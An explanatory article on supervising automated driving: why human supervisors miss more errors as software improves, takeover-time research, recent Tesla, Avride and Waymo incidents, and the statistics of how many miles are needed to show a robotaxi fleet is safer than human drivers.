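### Why better software can leave the risk unchanged

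The danger to the public depends on how often the software makes a dangerous error and on how often the person fails to correct it in time:

uncorrected errors per mile = dangerous errors per mile × share the person misses

The table shows four versions of an invented driver-assistance system, used by someone who drives 40 miles a day.

| Version | Dangerous errors | How often the owner sees one | Share missed | Uncorrected errors |
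|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 per 100 miles | Every 2 to 3 days | 1% | 1 per 10,000 miles |
| 2 | 1 per 1,000 miles | Every 25 days | 10% | 1 per 10,000 miles |
| 3 | 1 per 5,000 miles | Every 4 months | 60% | 1 per 8,300 miles |
| 4 | 1 per 100,000 miles | Every 7 years | 100% | 1 per 100,000 miles |

Version 2 makes a tenth as many errors as version 1, but the owner misses ten times the share of them, so the risk is the same. Version 3 is slightly more dangerous than version 1, although its software is 50 times better. Version 4 is the safest even if the owner never watches the road. The risk is highest in the middle, when the software is good enough that people stop watching but not good enough to drive alone.

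There is good reason to expect the share of missed errors to rise. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* describes how people's minds wander and they turn to their phones when driving becomes monotonous. They lose track of traffic and of what the software is doing, and may not have time to catch up when something goes wrong.

How fast the share of missed errors rises as software improves has to be measured. If the software makes a tenth as many errors and the person misses three times the share, the car is still about three times safer. Measuring this on the road is slow, because a system that errs once in 10,000 miles has to drive a million miles to produce 100 errors. It is also dangerous, because any error the person misses may injure someone. Researchers therefore stage the errors on test tracks and in simulators.

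### Crashing with eyes on the road

Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, tested 106 drivers in three experiments on a test track. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, give the details for 76 of them. Each of these 76 sat at the wheel of a Volvo XC90 that seemed to drive itself but was controlled by a safety driver in the back seat. The car followed another car at up to 70 km/h for half an hour. The researchers had told participants that the system had limits, for example with objects in the lane, and that they should intervene whenever necessary. Sixty of the 76 had classroom training. Anyone who looked away too long or too often got a warning.

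The car in front then swerved out of the lane, revealing either an inflatable car or a garbage bag about 60 metres ahead. The Volvo neither braked nor gave a warning. At 70 km/h, the driver had about three seconds before reaching the object. A driver who started braking within 1.7 seconds, at 7 metres per second squared, would have stopped in time, and one who steered could have waited longer.

About a third of the drivers hit the object, and 21 of the 76 (28%) did so while looking at it. Some never put their hands on the wheel. The 30 drivers who were required to keep their hands on the wheel crashed about as often as the others. Drivers hit the inflatable car about as often as the garbage bag, which suggests they didn't hit the bag just because it seemed not worth avoiding.

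Drivers' expectations seem to explain much of this. Of those who crashed, 95% said afterwards that they had expected the car to act, and only drivers who reported high trust in the automation crashed. Some may have been explaining away a mistake. The video recordings don't rely on drivers' own accounts, and they show that those who crashed generally reacted later at every step.

The 28% figure may not match the rate on real roads. With 76 drivers, sampling error gives a range of about 19% to 39%. Participants may also have assumed that the researchers would not let them come to harm. But they had only half an hour to learn to trust the car, whereas an owner may have months of trouble-free commuting. The study gives strong evidence that a person can watch the road and still fail to act, but not a reliable estimate of how often this happens.

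People do much better when the car warns them early enough to take over. *The automation effect* (Pipkorn, 2020) describes a second experiment, in which drivers did not need to supervise the automation and were told to take over shortly before a hazard came into view. Every driver took over and none collided. But a car can give this warning only if it detects that it is reaching its limits. In Tempe, Uber's software sounded its alert 0.2 seconds before impact.

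### How long people take to respond

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies of how long people take to brake, steer or press a button after a warning or the start of a hazard. The studies had 4,556 participants and yielded 520 average times for different conditions. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. A car at 50 km/h travels 38 metres in 2.72 seconds.

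| Comparison within the same studies | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a device | 1.33 s longer |
| Eyes closed, compared with staying alert | 1.19 s longer |
| Hands-free task that requires looking, compared with no task | 0.29 s longer |
| Warning, compared with none | 0.58 s shorter |
| Sound or vibration, compared with a visual warning alone | 1.41 s shorter |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | 1.00 s shorter |

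The results for closed eyes and for the type of warning each come from five or fewer studies. The last row matters most for predicting what drivers will do from laboratory results. A participant who has just been through one emergency expects another, but an owner whose car makes a dangerous error once a year is almost always in the position of a participant facing the first takeover.

The average of 2.72 seconds is not a safe figure to design around. Drivers respond in an average of 2.25 seconds in urgent situations and 3.95 seconds in the least urgent ones. Liang (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, notes that people who have more time generally respond more slowly but take over better. According to one review cited by Zhang and colleagues, less than 7 seconds is too short for a fully distracted driver, while according to another, 10 seconds is adequate.

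Nearly all the studies used simulators, and only five used a real car. Only 34 of the 520 averages came from tests without a warning, which is the situation a supervisor faces when the software fails to detect its own mistake. Martens and Zhang (2020) add in a lecture, *Transition from automated to manual driving*, that averages hide the slowest individuals, who are the most likely to crash. A driver who never responds has no takeover time to include in an average.

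They also point out that a fast takeover isn't necessarily a good one. In the simulator study *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, the driver assistance reached its limits in a bend, and all 32 drivers ended up in the oncoming lane. Part of their delay came from having to get their hands back to the wheel. In another simulator study, *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, drivers began to respond later with hands-off assistance than in ordinary driving, and had less time left before a collision.

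### What happens over months of use

A half-hour experiment can't show how habits change. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed volunteers over longer periods. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* describes people driving with Volvo's Pilot Assist, which steers and controls speed. After a month, they were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement from driving as at the start. They were also more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving manually.

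A later study of 29 Pilot Assist users found that they were distracted 30% of the time, according to Malay Mail (2024). They were much more likely to check their phones or eat than when driving unassisted, according to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*. Some were more distracted from the beginning, and others became more distracted over time.

The same release describes 14 people who had Tesla's Autopilot for a month. They drove more than 19,300 km with it and triggered 3,858 attention warnings, or about one every 5 km. They usually responded within about three seconds by nudging the steering wheel. Many learned the timing of the warnings well enough to stop them from escalating, and some used this to keep doing things other than watching the road. The software therefore recorded a response even when the driver had barely looked up.

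By contrast, MIT researchers who recorded Tesla owners in everyday driving concluded that the drivers stayed vigilant while using Autopilot. This conflicts less with the other studies than it seems to. If the software makes mistakes fairly often, as in version 1 of the invented system, those mistakes regularly remind owners to watch it. The Volvo in the track experiment drove perfectly until its only failure, so its drivers had no such reminders.

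The studies also measured different things. A driver who checks a phone on an empty, straight road counts as distracted, but may look up in time for the next difficult junction. Recordings of ordinary driving can show that people cope with common problems, but they are much less informative about rare ones, because a small group of owners may never encounter a failure like the one on the Volvo track. If a developer's software has improved since such a study, the developer can't rely on the result, because owners now get fewer reminders to pay attention.

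### Keeping the supervisor attentive

Carmakers can check whether the driver is applying force to the steering wheel. Autopilot used a torque sensor for this during the IIHS study, according to Quartz. Because the sensor measures force, a nudge satisfies it wherever the driver is looking. It can also miss a driver who is holding the wheel. One Tesla user interviewed for *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* said he or she had rested a hand on the wheel and was still told it wasn't there. Hands on the wheel did not prevent crashes on the Volvo track, though they might save time in a bend, where the driver must steer at once.

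A camera aimed at the driver's face is a better check because it can detect closed eyes or a long look down, like the Tempe operator's. It can't detect whether the driver understands that the car is about to hit something. But it can detect when a driver rarely watches the road, so it might have identified many of the drivers at risk on the Volvo track before the hazard appeared. Pipkorn and colleagues cite an analysis of the half hour before the hazard, which found that 70% of the drivers who later crashed had paid little attention to the road ahead.

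Detecting inattention helps only if the system acts on it. One response is a lockout, which stops drivers from using the system after repeated warnings. If the count resets whenever the driver nudges the wheel, someone who has learned the timing will never reach the limit, so the system should count warnings over a whole trip or longer. If the driver is asleep, switching the system off would leave nobody driving, so the car has to slow down and stop somewhere reasonably safe. That requires some of the abilities of an ADS.

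Companies that use paid safety drivers can put a second person in the car, as Uber did until about five months before the Tempe crash. If each person independently missed 10% of errors, together they would miss only 1%. But the same smooth ride can bore both of them, and a colleague who spots a hazard has to warn the driver, which may take too long in an emergency that lasts three seconds. The second person is probably more useful for noticing that the driver has picked up a phone.

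Limits on shift length should reduce tiredness, but they won't prevent misplaced trust. The drivers on the Volvo track developed it in only 30 minutes, and no practical shift is that short.

A company can test how well its safety drivers catch the car's errors by staging errors on a closed track at unpredictable times during a normal shift. If the drivers catch all of 300 staged errors, the company can be 95% confident that they miss fewer than 1% of errors like these. It would have to spread the tests over many drivers and repeat them after major software updates. It would also have to leave long gaps between staged errors, because frequent ones would keep the drivers unusually alert.

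### Autopilot and Full Self-Driving

Tesla's 2023 Autopilot recall addressed this weakness. NHTSA had been investigating Autopilot since August 2021, after Teslas hit parked emergency vehicles. On 12 December 2023, Tesla filed a recall of every model with any version of Autopilot, about 2.03 million vehicles. Tesla said in the filing that Autopilot's controls might not be prominent or extensive enough to stop drivers from misusing it. The defect was in how the car kept its driver involved, rather than in a particular steering or braking error.

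Tesla fixed the cars with a software update. According to Teslarati, a news site about the company, the update included extra checks when drivers used Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, off controlled-access highways or near traffic controls. Drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention would eventually lose access to Autosteer.

In 2024, NHTSA closed the investigation and opened a recall query into whether the remedy was adequate. It does not appear to have published an outcome. A useful evaluation would compare how long the same drivers looked away from the road, and how often they crashed per mile on Autopilot, before and after the update.

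In October 2024, NHTSA opened a separate investigation into how Full Self-Driving performs in reduced visibility, such as glare and fog. In March 2026, the agency upgraded this to an engineering analysis, which usually comes before a recall. The analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. The agency had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal.

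The inquiry concerns supervision as well as perception. Electrek reports that, according to the agency, the software failed to warn drivers when glare or fog blinded its cameras. Drivers could see the glare or fog but could not tell that the software was no longer handling it. Tesla has made an update to address the problem, but according to CBT News' *NHTSA escalates Tesla FSD investigation after additional crashes*, it might have prevented only three of the nine crashes.

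Another inquiry, opened in October 2025, covers traffic violations such as running red lights and changing lanes into oncoming traffic. According to Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), the inquiry involved 2.88 million cars and 58 reports, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people. In six of the crashes, a Tesla entered a junction on a red light and hit another vehicle. An attentive driver can check a traffic light without knowing anything about the software, so each of these crashes suggests that supervision failed too. The reports don't show how many other times drivers prevented a crash by braking.

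Two crashes in 2026 raised the same concern, though investigators have not yet established what the software was doing. On 19 June a Tesla Model 3 hit a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman. The car was reportedly using driver assistance, according to The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026). NHTSA opened a special crash investigation, one of nearly 50 involving Teslas since 2016.

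On 13 October a Tesla drove through a freeway closure in Fairfield, California, and struck a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving on, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026). If the car's logs confirm this, the driver monitoring failed at its most basic task. The California Highway Patrol said that driver assistance does not relieve drivers of responsibility, but holding drivers responsible does not make them more likely to watch the road.

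### Avride's safety drivers

Paid supervisors can fail in the same way. Avride runs test vehicles in Texas and has carried passengers in Dallas through Uber's app since December 2025, with an operator in the driver's seat. On 6 May 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation into 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin. NHTSA's *Automated Driving System (ADS) conflict avoidance, driving behavior competence and assertiveness* (2026) describes videos of cars changing lanes into other vehicles, failing to slow for traffic ahead and hitting stationary objects. In every crash, the automated system was driving and an operator was supervising it. The crashes damaged property and caused one alleged minor injury.

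According to *Avride under investigation for self-driving taxi crashes* (Jones, 2026), the reports mention an operator trying to intervene in only one of the crashes. The other operators may have tried without anyone recording it, and in some cases another driver turned into the robotaxi. Still, an operator was present at every crash, so this is a poor record for the safety measure.

The crashes alone can't show how good the operators were, because an error that an operator corrects doesn't become a crash. If the operators missed 16 dangerous errors and corrected 1,600, they caught 99%, but if they corrected only 16, they caught half. Avride reviewed its disengagements and near misses after the investigation began, so it should be able to estimate the share its operators caught, provided it doesn't count precautionary takeovers as corrected errors.

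On 19 August Avride filed a recall covering 223 vehicles. The company explains in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026) that the software could make a car veer or merge towards a vehicle in the next lane with little warning, leaving the operator with "inadequate time to intervene effectively". Avride refers to 21 incidents in the filing, rather than the 16 in NHTSA's notice, and doesn't explain the difference.

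Avride's explanation is plausible. If another car is one metre to the side and the robotaxi drifts towards it at one metre per second, the operator has one second to notice and steer back. That is less than half the 2.25-second average that Zhang and colleagues found in urgent situations. A trained operator with hands on the wheel should be faster than their participants, who started with their hands off it, but would still miss many such errors. So more attentive operators would not have been enough, and the software had to change.

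The company says updates released between January and March 2026 solved the problem by restricting sideways manoeuvres and blocking lane changes that might lead to a conflict. It finished installing them on 27 April, before NHTSA opened its investigation. In the summer it began adding a collision warning for the operator, and 60% of the fleet had it by 8 August.

The warning may help. However, Avride says the original software could carry out an inaccurate manoeuvre "with high confidence", and if the warning depends on the same prediction of where the other car will go, it may not sound when the operator needs it. Avride could check this by replaying the crashes and measuring how many seconds before impact the warning would have sounded.

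### The remote assistant in Austin

Remote assistants don't need to stay alert through hours of uneventful driving, because the car contacts them when its software has low confidence. But they see the scene only through the car's sensors, must understand it quickly and may give the car a wrong answer.

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin had stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles passed the bus. The Waymo car then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth vehicle passed before an agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and a vehicle behind it followed. There was no crash, according to the NTSB.

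The car's initial behaviour was correct, and it would have been safer without the answer. In the formula for supervised driving, the person can only remove errors, but a remote assistant can also add them, so a developer has to count both. In an invented example, a fleet asks 500 questions a week about stopped school buses, and the signals are active each time. If agents wrongly answer "No" to 1% of the questions, they cause five illegal passes a week, even if the software makes no mistakes.

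One of the two possible mistakes is also much more dangerous. The car may drive past children crossing the road if an agent wrongly says the signals are off, whereas it only waits a little longer if the agent wrongly says they are on. Waymo could therefore let one agent keep a car stopped but require two to agree before it goes. The car could also stay stopped while its cameras detect an extended stop arm, whatever the agents say. Both measures would cause some unnecessary waiting.

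The NTSB's investigation is still open, and its preliminary account doesn't explain why the agent answered "No". A poor video image, a badly worded question and a hurried agent would each need a different remedy. The account also omits the time between question and answer, the agent's workload, and any check on the agent's earlier answers. A regulator needs all of this information to judge remote assistance as a safety measure.

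Delay depends heavily on how many agents are on duty. If 1,000 cars each send one question an hour and an answer takes 30 seconds, the questions keep about eight agents busy. A company with 15 agents on duty could usually answer quickly. If a power cut makes each car send ten questions an hour, the work requires more than 80 agents, and the queue grows for as long as the power is out. A developer should also report the longest delays, because the average delay on an ordinary day is a poor guide to delays during such a surge.

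An audit should compare a random sample of answers with what the recordings show, including answers that led to no complaint or crash. In Austin the bus's own cameras provided independent evidence of what happened, but most wrong answers leave no such evidence. The audit should also report mistakes by type of question, because an agent who is nearly always right about double-parked vans may still be unreliable about school buses.

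Remote staff also have a role after a collision. When a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica eleven days later, an agent in Novi, Michigan, called 911 and then directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB. An empty car can't do this as well by itself. But the agent could not have prevented the impact, because the emergency was over before anyone there could have read a question about it.

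## How many miles are needed

Once a fleet drives without anyone at the wheel, its crash record no longer depends on how closely a safety driver was watching. How much the record can show about a particular type of crash depends on how often human drivers have that type of crash.

### The zero-failure formula

The simplest calculation treats deaths as a Poisson process, the standard model for rare events that occur independently at a steady average rate. If a fleet causes *r* deaths per mile on average, the expected number in *n* miles is *rn*, and the chance of seeing none is e^(−*rn*). That chance is about 14% when two deaths are expected and about 5% when three are expected.

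Suppose the developer wants to show that the death rate is below a target *r*, and the fleet has driven *n* miles without a death. If the true rate were at the target or above it, the chance of such a clean record would be at most e^(−*rn*). The developer wants this to be no more than 1 − *C*, where *C* is the chosen confidence level. Setting the two equal and taking logarithms gives

*n* = −ln(1 − *C*) ÷ *r*

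For 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is about 3. The fleet must therefore drive far enough for three deaths at the target rate, and have none.

*Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applies an almost identical formula to the 2013 American death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by this rate gives 275 million miles. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. If one person died during the test, the required distance would rise to about 435 million miles.

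A confidence of 95% means that a fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would have such a clean record only 5% of the time. This is different from a 95% chance that the fleet is safe enough, which also depends on what was known about the fleet beforehand, and this formula doesn't include that.

### Measuring a rate and proving an improvement

Driving 275 million miles without a death shows only that the fleet is no deadlier than human drivers. Kalra and Paddock also asked how many miles the fleet would have to drive to measure its death rate fairly closely, and how many to prove that it was 20% safer than human drivers.

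Random variation in a count is roughly the square root of the count, so measuring a rate to within 20% takes about 96 events. At the death rate for human drivers, it would take 8.8 billion miles of driving to record 96 deaths.

Proving an improvement depends on the gap between the human rate *r*₀ and the fleet's rate *r*₁:

*n* = *r*₁ × ((1.645 + 0.842) ÷ (*r*₀ − *r*₁))²

The 1.645 sets the confidence at 95%. The 0.842 sets the power at 80%, so a fleet that really is 20% safer has an 80% chance of passing the test. For deaths, the calculation gives 11 billion miles. Without the 0.842 it gives 5 billion, but a fleet that is 20% safer would then fail half the time.

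| Miles needed, from Kalra and Paddock | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| To show the rate is no higher, with no events | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| To measure the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| To prove a 20% improvement | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

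Demonstrating a 5% reduction in deaths would take 215 billion miles of driving. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers "cannot simply drive their way to safety".

The hypothetical fleet of 100 cars now looks small. By the end of 2025, Waymo's cars had driven 170.7 million rider-only miles (miles with no human driver in the car) in four cities, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). By June 2026, the total for the same cities was 262.7 million, based on figures from Waymo. That is 92 million miles in six months, or about 3.5 million a week. The hypothetical fleet would have driven 11 million miles in that time. Even at Waymo's pace, 11 billion miles would take about 60 years.

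### Large improvements and common crashes

A bigger improvement takes far fewer miles to prove. If software prevents 80% of crashes, the difference becomes clear over a distance in which human drivers would have had about 6 crashes. That number rises to about 19 for a 50% reduction and about 141 for a 20% reduction. Dividing these numbers by the human crash rates gives the miles needed, again for 95% confidence and 80% power.

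| Outcome | 80% fewer | 50% fewer | 20% fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police-reported crashes | 3.3 million | 10 million | 74 million |
| Injuries | 8.2 million | 25 million | 180 million |
| Deaths | 580 million | 1.8 billion | 13 billion |

Waymo's cars cover the distance in the top left cell in about a week, but they would take about 70 years to cover the distance in the bottom right cell. A company can therefore have overwhelming evidence that its cars crash less often while knowing very little about a modest change in deaths.

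The last column is slightly higher than Kalra and Paddock's figures because it uses exact Poisson probabilities, whereas they approximated the counts with a normal distribution. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that this approximation, also used in mileage estimates from Mobileye and Volvo, is inaccurate when crashes are few. The approximation makes little difference in Kalra and Paddock's 20% example, which involves dozens of deaths, but it matters for large improvements. For an 80% reduction in deaths, their formula gives 177 million miles, which is too low because even a fleet with no deaths needs 275 million.

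Nearly all the uncertainty in comparing robotaxi and human crash rates comes from the small number of robotaxi crashes. People sometimes object that a few hundred million robotaxi miles are too few to compare with the trillions that Americans drive, but the size of the human total matters little. Waymo gives the example of 34 crashes with an airbag deployment in 71.1 million miles, a rate 71% below the human one. The difference would still be statistically significant if the human rate came from only 10 million miles of driving.

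### Testing the assumptions

The formula assumes a constant rate of deaths per mile, but no fleet has one, because rain, darkness and busy junctions all change the risk. The total number of deaths still follows the formula if it uses the average rate, even when, for example, a tenth of the fleet's miles are in rain and rain is five times as dangerous as dry weather. The average changes only if the mix of driving conditions changes.

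**Representative roads.** The mix of driving conditions changes when a company expands. If a fleet's death rate were five times as high in rain, going from a tenth of its miles in rain to a fifth would raise its average death rate by 29% with no change in the software. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues that a comparison per mile is valid only if the human benchmark, geography, conditions and operating domain match. Some places also contribute little evidence to Waymo's total. Atlanta accounts for 8.6 million miles, in which average American drivers would be expected to have about 0.1 deaths, so conclusions about deaths there rest almost entirely on data from other cities.

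Some crashes kill several people, so deaths are not independent events. The blog Driverless Future points out that Kalra and Paddock should have counted fatal crashes instead of deaths. It cites 35,091 deaths in 32,166 fatal crashes. Correcting for this ratio raises the required distance from 275 million miles to about 300 million.

A fault in software that every car runs could greatly increase the number of miles needed. If a fault typically caused three fatal crashes before the company stopped the fleet, fatal crashes would come in groups of three. Long stretches without a death would then be more common at the same average death rate, so the fleet would need to drive 824 million miles without a death instead of 275 million.

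### New software and old miles

The last assumption, that the software stays the same, is false. On the strictest view, miles driven with earlier releases don't count toward the current one. A release that runs for eight weeks at Waymo's recent pace covers about 28 million miles. Human drivers would have about a 74% chance of covering that distance without a death, so a release with no deaths would be only weak evidence of safety. One release would have to stay in service for about a year and a half to reach 275 million miles, and during that time the company couldn't fix any faults it found.

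Waymo pools the miles from all its releases. It argues that splitting them would weaken the statistics, that recent miles make up much of the total, and that researchers routinely combine data from different versions of a safety technology. Pooling is reasonable for estimating how many crashes the service has prevented so far, but Waymo acknowledges that whether a new release is safe is a separate question.

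Miles driven on earlier versions of the software are useful but imperfect evidence of how safe the next release will be. Most of the software's behaviour probably carries over, so discarding the old record wastes evidence. But the school bus fault came in with an update that had passed Waymo's tests, so the company can't assume that each version is at least as safe as the last. Kalra and Paddock note that developers will improve the cars during a long test programme, which is good for safety but may mean that proving them safe takes still more miles.

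### Conservative Bayesian inference

Bayesian statistics can use evidence from before the first mile, such as simulations and design checks. An assessor first states how likely each possible death rate seems, then revises these probabilities as the miles accumulate. But few assessors could justify a probability for every possible rate, and when there are no deaths in the data, the result depends heavily on the probabilities they started with.

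*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses a method called conservative Bayesian inference, which requires much less from the assessor. The assessor states one belief, such as "I am 90% confident that the developer has met its safety goal". The method then considers every set of probabilities consistent with that belief and uses the one that gives the least favourable answer.

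In their example, the goal is a car 100 times safer than human drivers, and the assessor is 90% confident that the developer has met it. The claim to be shown is only that the car is no deadlier than human drivers. In the worst case, the 90% sits exactly at the goal and the other 10% sits just above the human rate, where the car is too dangerous but a clean record does least to reveal it. The calculation then has three steps:

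1. The starting odds that the car is safe enough are 90 to 10, or 9 to 1. For 95% confidence they have to reach 19 to 1, so the road evidence must multiply them by 19 ÷ 9, or about 2.1.
2. Over 69 million miles, a car that meets the goal has a 99% chance of causing no deaths. A car at the human rate has a 47% chance.
3. The first chance is 2.1 times the second, so 69 million miles without a death is just enough.

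That is a quarter of the 275 million miles in the classical calculation. But if the assessor starts only 10% confident, the odds must rise from 1:9 to 19:1, which takes 476 million miles.

The starting confidence matters much more than how ambitious the goal is. If the goal is to be five times safer instead of 100 times, an assessor who starts out 90% confident needs about 86 million miles, only slightly more than before. The hard part is justifying the 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this confidence could come from a simple safety subsystem that doesn't use machine learning, which engineers can verify by conventional methods. Waymo describes its own validation layer as AI-based, so it could use this approach only in part, if at all.

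A single death raises the distance needed from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion, using the same method and requiring the same 90% belief that the car is no deadlier than human drivers. The increase is so large because Zhao and colleagues allow for the possibility that a car that meets the goal is almost perfect, with one death in 10¹⁵ miles. If so, a death would be nearly conclusive evidence that the car had missed the goal.

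Such a low limit is unrealistic for crashes counted regardless of fault, because a speeding driver can hit a robotaxi waiting at a red light. If the best achievable rate is one death in 10 billion miles, the required mileage after one death falls to about 500 million. The method is conservative about the assessor's probabilities, but it doesn't correct for a badly chosen limit.

Zhao and colleagues also use it to apply evidence from miles driven with an old version of the software to a new one, or from miles driven in one city to another. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death.

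| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

At Waymo's pace, driving 19 million miles takes five to six weeks and 170 million takes almost a year. Good regression testing therefore greatly reduces the miles needed, if it justifies moving from 80% to 99%. A developer could check this against its past updates. If one in 20 made something dangerous worse, 99% is too high.

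The last row requires more than the 69 million miles needed to test the new version from scratch, because the 69 million figure assumes the assessor is already 90% confident that the new version itself meets the goal. In the table, the assessor knows only that the new version is probably no worse than the old one.

Regulators don't have to settle the question of safety before the first car is deployed. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, describe an approach by Bishop and colleagues called "confidence bootstrapping", which links each stage of a deployment to a conservative prediction for the next stretch of driving. In a simple version, suppose an assessor is 90% confident that the software has no fault that could kill someone. After any distance without such a death, the chance of driving the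 same distance again without one is at least 97%, however dangerous the software is if it does have such a fault. The chance of driving another tenth of that distance without one is at least 99.6%. Expanding a fleet in small steps therefore limits the risk at each step, though the 90% confidence still needs to be justified.

### What 271 million miles show about deaths

By June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles in five areas. At the 2025 American rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, about three deaths would be expected over that distance. The zero-failure formula gives almost exactly the same distance, so a record with no deaths would only just support the claim that the cars are no deadlier than average.

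Waymo doesn't report fatal crashes separately, but its other figures imply that its analysis includes at most three. The company reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse than its human benchmark, a difference of 55 crashes. That implies about 58 expected crashes and 3 actual ones. The category includes fatal crashes, regardless of who was at fault. The analysis leaves out freeways, crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car, and cases for which Waymo hadn't obtained the police report. An exact count has to come from the federal crash reports, which record deaths.

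| Fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles | Chance that an average fleet would do as well or better | Highest rate consistent with the record, per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 1.1 |
| 1 | 20% | 1.7 |
| 2 | 43% | 2.3 |
| 3 | 65% | 2.9 |

With even one fatal crash, the record can't show that Waymo's cars are less deadly than average, but it doesn't suggest that they are more deadly either.

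The table uses the national death rate as the rate at which a car is involved in a fatal crash. The true rate for human drivers is probably higher, since many fatal crashes involve more than one vehicle. If the average fatal crash involved 1.5 vehicles, human drivers would be expected to be involved in about four fatal crashes over this distance. A fleet no better than average would then have at most one about 8% of the time, so having only one would not establish that a fleet is safer than average. The national rate also includes deaths on freeways and rural roads, and deaths on motorcycles, whose death rate Kalra and Paddock put at about 20 times the overall rate. Waymo advises against using a national average and has published local benchmarks for fatal crashes.

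Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to detect a statistically significant difference in fatalities where it operates. It also says its cars are designed to reduce or remove the leading causes of fatal crashes, such as speeding, impairment and distraction. That design and the fall in serious injuries are both good reasons to expect fewer deaths. But the software could introduce new causes of death, and only a longer driving record can show how common those are.

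If the fatal crash rate of Waymo's cars is really 80% below the national rate, they will probably have driven enough miles to prove it by early 2028, assuming they keep up the pace of early 2026. If the true reduction is 50%, proving it would take until about 2034. Faster growth would bring both dates forward.

### Near-misses and hard braking

A developer who can't wait that long can count more frequent events, such as dangerous near-misses. If a fleet had one every 10,000 miles and drove as much as Waymo's, it would have about 350 a week, and the developer would notice within a day if an update halved the rate. But to conclude that deaths had also halved, the developer would have to know that the update hadn't changed the share of near-misses that end in a death.

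Such a ratio can give the wrong answer, as it does for Waymo. Waymo's human benchmark has 58 serious crashes for about 1,024 crashes with any injury. Its cars had about 183 crashes with an injury, so the human ratio would predict about 10 serious ones. There were three, too large a difference to be due to chance. The ratio would instead predict too few serious crashes for a car that rarely has minor bumps but fails to detect pedestrians at night.

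Counts of hard braking also miss cases in which the car fails to brake, as in Tempe. A near-miss log that relies on the car's own perception has the same gap, since it won't include a cyclist the software never detected. To find such cases, someone has to check a sample of ordinary driving against the raw recordings or an outside camera.

Engineers also have to log different kinds of error separately. Salako and Muhammad consider a monitor that can stop the car from carrying out a dangerous plan. It can intervene needlessly or fail to intervene when it should, and they show that treating these as one kind of error can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to be cautious. They also note that a safe outcome after braking doesn't prove that the braking was necessary, so engineers need to replay these events as they do takeovers.

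To validate a substitute measure, a developer should define a near-miss in advance and use the counts from one period to predict injury crashes in the next, separately for each city and software release. The predictions should remain accurate after updates as well as between them. Waymo's 183 injury crashes are enough for a rough test across the whole fleet, though only about seven of them were in Atlanta. Its three serious crashes are too few to test predictions of crashes that severe, and deaths are too rare to validate predictions of them.

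Near-misses are more useful as a warning. If dangerous near-misses double after an update, the developer has good reason to halt the rollout, even without knowing how many deaths they represent. Zhao and colleagues similarly consider the trend in disengagements helpful for planning but unsuitable for claims about safety.

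## Comparing crash rates with human drivers

Fatal crashes are still too rare for a useful comparison, but Waymo's cars have driven far enough to compare injuries and airbag deployments. The fleet's crash rate is simple to calculate from its crashes and miles. It is harder to find a human rate that counts the same types of crashes on the same kinds of road.

### Building the human benchmark

The analyst first has to choose types of crashes that appear in both sets of records. Police databases leave out many minor bumps, whereas the Standing General Order originally required companies to report any contact that caused damage. Waymo says that in 41% of its reported collisions with vehicles or objects, the impact changed speeds by less than 1 mph.

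Since June 2025, companies have had to report a crash without injuries only if it caused more than $1,000 of damage, involved a single vehicle, or involved the automated car striking something. Waymo (2025) points out that no database of human drivers' crashes follows such a lopsided rule, so the company stopped comparing property-damage crashes. It now focuses on crashes with any reported injury, an airbag deployment, or a serious injury or death. An injury counts whether the person was in the Waymo car, in another vehicle or on foot.

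The human crash rate has to count vehicles involved in crashes, because a fleet's crash rate does. Waymo leaves out crashes in which its car was legally parked, since police databases treat a parked car as a fixed object.

To compare Waymo's cars with human drivers in similar vehicles on similar roads, the company's researchers use state crash and mileage records from the counties where the cars operate. They include only passenger vehicles and exclude freeways.

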